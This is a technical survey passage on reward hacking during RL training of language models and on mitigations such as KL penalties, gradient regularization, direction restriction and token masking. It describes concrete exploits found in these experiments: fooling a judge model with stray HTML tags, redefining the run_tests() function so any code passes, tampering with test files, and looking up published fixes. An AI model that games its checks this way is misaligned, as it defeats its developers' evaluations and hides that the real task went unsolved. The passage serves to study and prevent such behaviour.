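Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In half of the runs, a rule compared the final answer with the known solution. In the other half, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge from the same model family received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's reasoning, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. In both cases, correctness was worth up to 2 points, and following the required format up to 3 more.

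The table shows accuracy on test problems at the end of training. The 0.5B figures are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% |

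With the model judge, the unrestrained 1.5B policy lost nearly all of its ability to answer correctly. The 0.5B policy fooled the same judge with responses that contained excessive brackets and new HTML tags. The judge gave these high scores even though its prompt contained the correct answer. Accuracy peaked early in the 0.5B run, but the judge's scores kept rising.

The KL penalty added 54 points for the 1.5B policy. The judge was still worse than the rule, under which the same policy with the same penalty reached 72.4%. For the 0.5B policy, the penalty added only 3.5 points, less than the standard deviation of the unrestrained runs.

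The rule-based reward left much less to exploit, and under it the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's score by 7.9 points. The 1.5B policy lost half a point, too little to interpret without repeated runs. The smaller model probably lost more because it started at 3.0% and had to change more to do well.

A better choice of β might have reduced these drawbacks. The researchers used 0.05, carried over from their preference experiments, without tuning it. They tried two learning rates for the unrestrained and gradient-regularized runs, but list only one for the KL runs. Gradient regularization, which penalizes steep reward gradients, had the highest accuracy in all four columns.

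A better judge can also replace a restraint. The 0.5B policy reached about the same accuracy with a 4B judge and no restraint as it did with the 1.5B judge and gradient regularization. The first run took 88 minutes and the second took 84.

The last checkpoint may not be the best one, even when the check is reliable. Ackermann and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on MATH, a harder set of problems, with a rule-based reward and no restraint, and sorted the test questions into five groups by difficulty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose by 0.9 points in the easiest group and fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points in the other four. They call this a form of reward hacking because the policy concentrated on easy questions. It could equally be ordinary overtraining, since the rule still graded answers correctly. Either way, stopping earlier would have given better accuracy on the harder questions.

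### When a KL penalty preserves errors

A KL penalty can also lower accuracy by preserving mistakes that training would otherwise remove. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show this on a task small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplies two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 questions, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. For each question, the checker accepts the right answer and one particular wrong answer.

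In one version, the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each of 64 questions. Training without a penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. All the questions share the network's parameters, so learning to avoid a wrong answer on the 63 questions where it was rejected also made it less likely on the one where it was accepted.

At β = 0.3, the wrong share returned to its starting level and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten seeds. The closed-form optimum predicts this because it leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged.

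When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the effect of training reversed, and GRPO with no penalty raised the share of wrong answers by 66 points. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only if the starting model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach. A KL penalty should therefore be most useful against an exploit that works on every problem, such as switching off the tests in a programming task.

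### A test function the policy can overwrite

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built an environment with a known loophole. They gave Qwen3-4B medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. A note at the end of each prompt names the function that will check the solution, run_tests(). The policy can define this function itself, although the prompt doesn't mention this. If the policy does so, its version replaces the real one, and any solution passes as long as the new function raises no error.

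The researchers count a response as reward hacking if the code passes its own version of the tests but fails the real ones. If a solution is correct but also redefines the function, they count it separately as an attempt.

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of responses. After 200 steps of GRPO, it hacked in 79%, and in another 14% it gave a correct solution but also redefined the function. The model found the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. Policies trained the same way without the loophole hacked in about 0% of responses. These results are averages over three seeds, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) later repeated the training with ten seeds.

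Some of the replacement functions were empty. Others printed results without checking them, or contained incorrect tests that matched the policy's wrong solution. Wong and colleagues drew the function's name from a list of ten for evaluation, so the policy had not simply memorised one name.

A reward cap would not prevent this exploit, because a hack earns as much as a correct solution. None of these LeetCode experiments tested token masking. A top-p mask might block the exploit where the policy starts to write the extra function, if that continuation is initially rare enough. But if the policy learned to favour that continuation, an NLPO mask would permit it after the next refresh.

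### A KL penalty under two different prompts

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty against this loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 updates under a system prompt (an instruction placed before every problem) describing an expert programmer. One set of runs had no penalty, and another had the usual KL penalty with a weight of 0.05.

Their own method, persona-preserving regularization, penalizes the KL divergence from the policy to the starting model only on responses to problems given without a system prompt. The policy still earns its reward under the programmer prompt. The idea is that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so preserving that persona should stop bad behaviour learned under one prompt from spreading to others.

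Each cell gives accuracy on the real tests, then the reward hacking rate, both in percent. The spreads are standard deviations over three seeds.

| System prompt at test time | Before training | Plain GRPO | KL, training prompt | KL, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer (as in training) | 38.0 / 0 | 45.4 ± 6.3 / 49.8 ± 7.8 | 40.7 ± 1.8 / 0 | 44.2 ± 3.8 / 0.2 ± 0.4 |
| None (default) | 43.3 / 0 | 43.3 ± 2.4 / 41.8 ± 6.2 | 42.0 ± 2.4 / 0 | 45.1 ± 1.5 / 0 |
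| Helpful assistant | 37.3 / 0 | 43.3 ± 5.2 / 54.7 ± 7.2 | 38.9 ± 2.1 / 0 | 42.7 ± 1.2 / 0 |
| Forbids reward hacking | 39.3 / 0 | 44.0 ± 5.5 / 53.6 ± 8.7 | 39.6 ± 2.0 / 0 | 44.9 ± 3.4 / 0 |

Both penalties nearly eliminated the exploit. Without a penalty, the policy hacked in more than half of its responses, even when the prompt included an instruction not to.

The usual KL penalty also seems to have removed most of the benefit of training. Averaged over the four prompts, accuracy was 39.5% before training, 44.0% with plain GRPO, 40.3% with the usual penalty and 44.2% with the penalty under the default prompt. This order is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Under the training prompt, the 4.7-point gap between plain GRPO and the usual penalty is smaller than the standard deviation of the plain GRPO runs. The other three prompts don't add much independent evidence, because they test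 the same few policies.

Plain GRPO is also an awkward baseline for accuracy, since about half of its responses were hacks. Comparing the penalized policy with one trained without the loophole, as in Wong and colleagues' baseline, would show more clearly how much the penalty reduces accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues varied the weight only for their own method, from 0.01 to 1. Hacking stayed at or below 0.7% at every weight under the four prompts in the table, and accuracy fell towards that of the usual penalty as the weight rose. Under another prompt, which explains the loophole and invites the policy to use it, the policy trained with the smallest weight hacked in 7.6% of responses. A weight of 0.01 might have been enough for the usual penalty too, with less loss of accuracy, but they report results for that penalty only at 0.05.

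### Whether zero hacking means a safe optimum

A hacking rate of zero could mean that the penalty outweighs the exploit's reward, in which case longer training would change nothing, or that the run ended before the exploit could spread. Zhao and colleagues did not test which is true. Their settings suggest the second explanation, but this is an inference.

Code that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5 points, and code that passes earns 3.5, whether it solves the problem or exploits the loophole. If the exploit starts with a probability of 0.09%, switching to it completely produces a divergence of 7.0 nats. With a penalty weight of 0.05, that subtracts 0.35 points, while the exploit adds 3. Even for an exploit that starts at one in a million, the penalty would be only 0.69 points. The optimal policy would therefore hack on almost every problem it can't solve. The policy trained with the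 usual penalty was far from that optimum, since it failed about 59% of the test problems under the training prompt and hacked on none of them. GRPO rescales rewards and estimates the penalty differently, which changes the exact figures but doesn't make a rare exploit much less attractive.

A policy that hacked only under the programmer prompt would incur no penalty under the default prompt. Zhao and colleagues produced something close to such a policy with supervised training on examples of hacking. With a penalty under the default prompt, Qwen3-4B hacked in 74.2% of responses under the training prompt and 10.7% on average under others. They attribute the lack of hacking after reinforcement learning to the penalty, which makes hacks rare everywhere, so the policy seldom samples one that the reward could reinforce.

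The policy probably did sample some hacks or attempts. A 200-step run in Wong and colleagues' setup generates 51,200 responses, and about 46 of them would be hacks or attempts if the starting rate never changed. The penalty may have reversed each small increase in the rate before the next hack appeared. In that case the low rate could last a long time without being optimal, and a higher learning rate or an unlucky batch might end it.

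The evaluation could also have missed the early stages of an increase. If the policy answers each of the 150 test problems once per seed, three seeds give 450 responses per prompt, and a single hack is a rate of 0.2%. Finding no hacks in 450 responses is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, several times the rate before training.

For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs, most of them with the test-overwriting loophole, and recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks. Onset depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem, but it also varied between runs with identical settings. Hacking tended to start earlier with more responses per problem. A higher initial hacking rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. When the researchers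 used five runs to predict the median onset of five others, the average error was 23.5%.

A more convincing test of a KL penalty would train with the penalty for several times as long as unpenalised runs take to start hacking. If the hacking rate were still near zero across many seeds, developers could rely on the penalty in practice, even if the theoretically optimal policy hacks.

### Restricting the direction of updates

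Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction in which training can change the network, but not how far it moves. They compared the weight changes in a clean run and a hacking run at steps 20 and 80. In the clean run, the main direction of change stayed much the same, with an average similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical. The similarity was roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run.

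Their method uses a clean run as a guide:

1. Train the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean examples.
2. Break the change in each weight matrix into separate directions, ordered by size, and keep the largest K.
3. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions, with more weight on the larger ones.

When K is 1, each update can change a matrix's output along only one direction. A larger K lets the policy learn more, but also gives it more capacity to learn the exploit.

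The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and measured the true reward on problems without it.

| Training | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Restricted, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
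| Restricted, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The ordinary run reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, and then its true reward collapsed. The restriction delayed this considerably. With K = 1, the proxy reward did not reach that level within 400 steps. With K = 5 or 10, the policy showed no hacking up to step 200.

If the listed batch size counts responses, the second epoch ends at about step 190. The table would then stop just before the policies with a K of 5 or 10 may have begun to hack, so their high scores after two epochs are evidence of a delay, not lasting protection.

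The runs all peak at fairly similar values. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have given 0.505, compared with 0.541 for the best restricted run. The table has no spreads, so it is unclear whether that difference is reliable. As with reward shaping, the main benefit was a longer period in which to stop training. The restriction also requires clean worked examples, which developers may not have for a new task.

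Gradient regularization only delayed the collapse here, although it had worked well with the GSM8K judge. A loophole that works on every problem may be a broad, stable peak in the reward, which the method does not discourage. Every run also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which was too weak to prevent hacking.

### Hacking that retreats and returns

The simplest stopping rule is to watch for hacking and end the run when it appears. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a pattern that would mislead anyone using it. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems, again with GRPO and a policy that could rewrite the test function. Training went through three phases, with all five seeds of both models following the same pattern:

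- **Steps 0 to 10:** The policy often rewrote the tests, but its versions still contained real checks, which its own solutions failed. These attempts earned little.
- **Steps 10 to 25:** It mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **After step 25:** It returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. Hacking soon dominated.

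After 200 steps, Phi hacked in 99.9% of test responses and Llama in 78.9%. Without access to the test function, Phi solved 1.2% of the problems and Llama 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for models trained without the loophole. These runs also used a KL coefficient of 0.001, one fiftieth of the weight that Zhao and colleagues used.

Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a shortage of reward from correct solutions. When they trained on easy and medium problems instead, Phi kept solving them and never went back to hacking, but Llama solved fewer and started hacking again. They also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256, and found that hacking returned sooner with lower limits.

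Accuracy on the real tests is a better basis for deciding when to stop training than the hacking rate or the first hacking attempt. The hacking rate fell between steps 10 and 25, which could mislead a developer into concluding that the policy had learned not to hack. Attempts were common from the first step, so stopping at the first one would end training before the policy had learned anything useful. Counting failed attempts to change the tests also helps, since here they came before the successful ones.

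If a KL penalty slows the policy's progress on hard problems, it leaves more problems on which the policy can earn the full reward only by hacking. None of these experiments measured whether this makes hacking more likely to return later.

Changing the order of the training problems can delay reward hacking. In Deng, Bie and Ponomareva's runs, starting with the easiest problems, a common choice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. This may be because the hard problems then came together at the end, when honest reward was scarce. The researchers used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to choose four better orders, which in real training delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. Accuracy measured before the onset, as if training had stopped there, was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

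## What large training runs report

Developers of large models often publish technical reports that explain which restraints they used and why, but these reports rarely include controlled comparisons. Large runs are expensive. Microsoft AI (2026) used 4,864 processors for its largest reinforcement learning job. Developers also usually change several parts of the recipe from one run to the next. If a developer drops the KL penalty and gets a good model, the penalty was evidently not essential, but keeping it might still have reduced reward hacking.

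### From a tuned KL penalty to none

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few reports to compare several values of the KL coefficient β. The researchers used PPO with rule-based rewards for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check, and tried values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Policies trained with a smaller β moved further from the starting model, and a larger KL divergence usually went with a lower average score across the wider set of tests. Some outputs were clearly overoptimized, even though they were scored by rules rather than a reward model.

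The following year, several developers removed the KL penalty from reasoning training. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without it. The paper argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. It tests its other changes to GRPO one after another, but does not test removing the KL penalty.

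The Chinese developer Zhipu also left the KL term out of reasoning training for GLM-4.5 in 2025. According to Lambert, Zhipu said it did the same for the successor, GLM-5, "to accelerate RL improvement". The Allen Institute dropped the penalty for Olmo 3, a year after Tülu 3, and the developers wrote that this caused neither overoptimization nor unstable training.

Lambert helped develop TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, and gives one direct comparison from it. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. The collapses were a problem on long tasks, as instability grew once the agent took more than 10 turns and was absent below 5.

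Removing the penalty doesn't always lead to runaway drift. Lambert shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with a β of zero and a rule-based reward. The reward climbed over about a million episodes, while the KL divergence rose at first and then fluctuated. One possible reason is that a policy learning from its own responses tends to find solutions close to where it started. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues that supports this. They also found that the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot of its old tasks.

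### Reference resets in long runs

NVIDIA's *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) kept the KL penalty for a run of more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The researchers argued that the case for dropping the penalty came mostly from training base models that had not yet seen supervised examples. Their 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already write coherent reasoning, so keeping the trained model close to it was still useful. As in *Scaling Up RL*, they reset the reference model and the optimizer when progress on held-out tasks stalled.

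Despite the KL penalty and the resets, responses suddenly grew longer partway through training because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The team then penalised responses that did not end properly. This targeted the fault directly, whereas a tighter KL penalty would also have restrained useful changes.

DeepSeek also used resets for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on rule-based rewards without supervised examples. The run had 10,400 steps and a β of 0.001, and the current policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps. With that β, a divergence of 10 nats reduces the objective by 0.01, while a correct answer earns 1. If each of the 26 stretches between resets had reached its optimum, the final policy would have been the same as one trained to its optimum without resets at a β of about 0.00004.

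Neither developer published a matching run without resets. In the controlled tests on Reddit summaries, resets beat a fixed penalty for three of four models. Those tests are better evidence that resets can help, but they used learned rewards.

### A penalty towards the latest policy

Moonshot AI's Kimi models use another kind of penalty. Lambert describes the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 as having no KL penalty and no reference policy. However, the training objective in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) does contain a term that resembles one. Leaving out its clipping, the objective for each token is

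ratio × (reward − group mean) − τ × [ln new(token) − ln old(token)]²,

where "old" is the policy that wrote the responses, "new" is the policy after the update, the ratio is new(token)/old(token), and τ sets the strength of the penalty. For small changes, the average of the squared term is about twice the KL divergence between the two policies. The penalty therefore limits each round of updates much as a KL penalty would, but nothing holds the policy near its original starting point.

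A calculation shows how much this matters for reward hacking. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) writes an idealised version of the Kimi loss for whole responses, in which each iteration compares the new policy with the current one. With a suitable baseline, the loss is zero when the new policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × reward) and rescales the results, so 1/η has the same role as β. Suppose an exploit starts at one in a million and earns 1 point more than any other response. With a very strong penalty, equivalent to a β of 10, its odds grow by only 10.5% per iteration. But the growth compounds:

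| Iterations | Share of exploits, penalty towards the current policy | Share of exploits, penalty towards the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.015% | 0.00011% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 0.00011% |
| 138 | 50% | 0.00011% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 0.00011% |

A KL penalty for diverging from the current policy delays the exploit, while an equally strong penalty for diverging from the original model would almost prevent it. The second penalty would also almost prevent any improvement that was as rare as the exploit at the start of training, so developers of reasoning models don't want it.

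Moonshot says it masked tokens to keep the training of Kimi K2.5 stable. Large training systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute updates. The two programs hold the same parameters but round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Some responses also come from an older version of the policy. Moonshot set a token's gradient to zero when the log-ratio between the new and old probabilities fell outside a fixed interval, and found this essential for stable training on long tasks with tools.

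IcePop, a similar filter that Ringtech describes in a blog post, drops a token from the update when the ratio of its probabilities in the two programs falls outside a set range. According to Lambert, GLM-5 also uses IcePop, while the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026) keeps the log-ratio interval.

### Reusing the sampling mask

Token masking has returned in large runs for the same reason. If the generating program samples with a top-p mask but the training program computes probabilities over the full vocabulary, they assign different probabilities to the same token even before training changes the model. If the mask keeps exactly 97% of the probability, a token with a probability of 0.500 is sampled at a rate of 0.515, so its ratio starts at 0.97 instead of 1.

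DeepSeek's solution for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, was to store the set of permitted tokens at each position during sampling and apply the same mask when computing the update. The policy that generated the samples and the policy being trained are then limited to the same tokens. DeepSeek found that combining this mask with top-p sampling kept the language of the responses consistent during training.

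Microsoft adopted the method to train MAI-Thinking-1, its first in-house reasoning model, and set p to 0.97. Without the mask, updates to tokens outside the permitted set could make training diverge within a few steps. A larger p would have allowed more exploration but required storing and transferring larger masks.

Microsoft's recipe has no KL term in its published objective. It relies on limits on individual updates, including a controller that adjusts ratio clipping to keep the policy's randomness near a target. If the policy becomes too predictable, the controller raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, whereas a restraint on rare behaviour would slow those gains.

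The mask can reduce stray foreign-language words in a model's text. As Microsoft allowed longer responses, such words began to appear in its model's reasoning, along with jumps in the mismatch between the two programs. The developers added a reward for English that fell with each non-English word, but they found top-p sampling about as effective against single, unlikely foreign tokens. The mask in NLPO may have helped in a similar way in the GRUE runs with weak sentiment classifiers.

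Neither company reports testing whether the mask reduces reward hacking, and the mask may do little against a persistent exploit. Microsoft's generating program received new parameters every five gradient steps, so the mask followed the policy closely. Once training has made an exploit's tokens likely, the mask permits them, as it does in NLPO.

### Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, mask far fewer tokens and give a mathematical argument for doing so. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose that rounding differences change every logit by at most ε. The log-probability of a token with probability p then changes by at most about

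2 × ε × (1 − p).

The limit is 0.02ε for a token with a probability of 0.99 and close to 2ε for a very unlikely token. The errors on unlikely tokens also tend to go in one direction, because the generating program is more likely to sample a rare token when rounding has raised its probability. The rare tokens in the training data are therefore disproportionately ones whose probability was too high, and these errors accumulate over thousands of tokens.

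The method keeps a token only if its probability is at least e^−13, or about 2.3 millionths, of the most likely token's probability. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.60, the cutoff is about 1.4 millionths. Both programs apply this rule to their own probabilities and rescale those that remain, and the training program computes gradients only over the tokens it keeps.

Pruning changes the objective slightly. Li and colleagues prove that the expected reward changes by at most the maximum reward times the number of tokens times the largest probability removed at any step. With a maximum reward of 1 and 16,384 tokens, removing one millionth of the probability at each step could change the expected reward by at most about 0.016.

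The argument doesn't justify such a low cutoff. The limit on the error is 1.8ε for a token with a probability of 10% and 2ε for a token with a probability of one in a million, so by this measure the rarer token is hardly less reliable. Li and colleagues say e^−13 was a good balance in their experiments, but they don't give results for any other value.

They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. They compared pruning with an unmodified algorithm and with two methods that correct for the mismatch by weighting or discarding tokens. The unmodified run collapsed early, as the divergence between the two programs rose sharply. With pruning, that divergence stayed stable and the model kept improving. Combining pruning with the method that discards mismatched tokens gave the best result, a score 26.55% higher in relative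 terms than the unmodified run's peak. The test used problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each. The comparison covers one model, and the published results do not report variation between seeds.

The KL divergence in these experiments is between two programs that run the same policy, so it doesn't measure drift from a reference model. Li and colleagues also didn't look for reward hacking, and the cutoff is probably too low to prevent it. In the LeetCode environment where a policy could overwrite its tests, about 0.09% of the starting model's responses did so or tried to. If a single choice accounted for that 0.09%, its probability would be about 400 times the highest possible cutoff.

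### Limiting the steps on preference rewards

DeepSeek's 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, later published in *Nature*, has the clearest example of early stopping against reward hacking in a large run. DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for R1-Zero because it had found that learned reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes more compute. DeepSeek-R1 also had to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation, which rules can't score, so its second stage of reinforcement learning included reward models trained on preferences.

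That stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the preference-based rewards were active only in the last 400. DeepSeek explains that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In a supplementary figure, the reward from the helpfulness model rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls.

The figure shows a pattern consistent with overoptimization, but the reward model was scoring a different skill from programming. The policy may have learned to exploit the reward model, or it may have lost some of its programming ability while learning to chat. Microsoft saw a similar decline, plausibly caused by forgetting, when training MAI-Thinking-1. The final stage of training concentrated on safety and style, and performance on complex reasoning slowly worsened unless the developers kept some science, mathematics and programming problems in the mixture.

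DeepSeek doesn't compare 400 steps with other limits, so the number is not a guide for other models. The order of training is easier to transfer. DeepSeek trained first and longest on the rewards it trusted most, then briefly on the less reliable ones. This limits how long the model can exploit a reward model, and it doesn't shorten the training on reasoning.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint is not always possible in runs of this size. When numerical errors made a run collapse, Microsoft often found that the errors had affected the parameters many steps earlier. It instead collected about a million successful responses from the run, trained an earlier model to imitate them, and continued reinforcement learning from there. Before training on the responses, it could filter out any that showed reward hacking. Unlike a KL penalty, this filter can remove a known exploit while keeping everything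 else the policy has learned, but only if someone recognises the exploit.

### Bounding and combining learned rewards

Microsoft's reward model for helpfulness scores each response from 1 to 5. The training reward is the model's probability for the top score, so it can't exceed 1. Like the sigmoid in Preference as Reward, this makes the last gains small, since a response that already has a 98% chance of the top score can gain only another 0.02. Microsoft found this reward more stable than the alternatives it considered, but gives no figures. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which Microsoft kept, can magnify those small gains.

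A bound doesn't help when a reward model fails to detect a serious fault. In an audit of MAI-Thinking-1's responses, the reward model gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of those that broke the safety policy. A weighted average could have let good style compensate for unsafe content, so Microsoft gave every response that failed the safety check the minimum reward, whatever its other scores.

For some other prompts, a secondary reward counted only when all the responses in a group tied on the more important one. The style judges used three levels, which the developers considered harder to exploit than a finer scale. The developers also penalised responses that were longer than the normal range for the prompt, to limit padding, and responses that were shorter, so that the policy could not raise its reward by making its answers far too short.

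Moonshot likewise scored Kimi K2.5's open-ended responses with several sets of judging criteria, to reduce reward hacking and overfitting to a single preference signal. Neither company reports how much these measures reduced reward hacking. Their use shows that developers who train on learned rewards still expect reward hacking and now address much of it in the design of the reward.

### Why practice differs by type of reward

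DeepSeek-V3.2 kept a KL penalty but varied its strength by subject. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics. It also corrected GRPO's estimate of the KL divergence by adding the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old policy's, which gave the penalty its intended gradient.

The difference between subjects arises partly because their scorers fail in different ways. A reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text, so divergence from the starting model is a rough warning that its scores may be wrong. Divergence gives no such warning when a program compares a number with the known answer, because the program is equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar text.

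The KL penalty also limits reasoning training more than conversational training, because developers want a reasoning policy to keep improving over thousands of steps. Conversational training starts from a model that already writes well, so improvements that stay closer to its usual text may be enough. Measuring divergence requires running a second copy of the model, which takes considerable compute for models such as the trillion-parameter one in *Kimi K2* (2025).

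Lambert concludes that rewards from a checking program are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models, and Microsoft's developers report the same from training for instruction following. But a reliable answer check doesn't protect an agent's whole environment. When Microsoft trained its model to fix bugs in real software projects, a monitoring model and human reviewers found three main exploits:

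- **Searching the internet:** The tasks came from public repositories, so the agent could look up the published fix. Microsoft disabled internet access or restricted it to what a task needed.
- **Searching the project's history:** The fix was sometimes stored in later changes to the code. The developers removed everything recorded after the starting point of the task.
- **Tampering with tests:** The developers restored any test files that the agent had changed, and added the hidden tests only at grading.

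These fixes remove ways to cheat regardless of what the policy has learned, but they leave gaps. An agent can still alter the testing software or redefine when two values count as equal, and Microsoft relies on monitoring to catch this.

A KL penalty might have reduced some of these exploits. In the small LeetCode experiments, it nearly eliminated test tampering for the length of the run, though it appeared to lower accuracy somewhat. But competent programmers routinely look through a project's history, so the starting model probably does this often too, and a penalty on divergence from that model would do little to prevent it.
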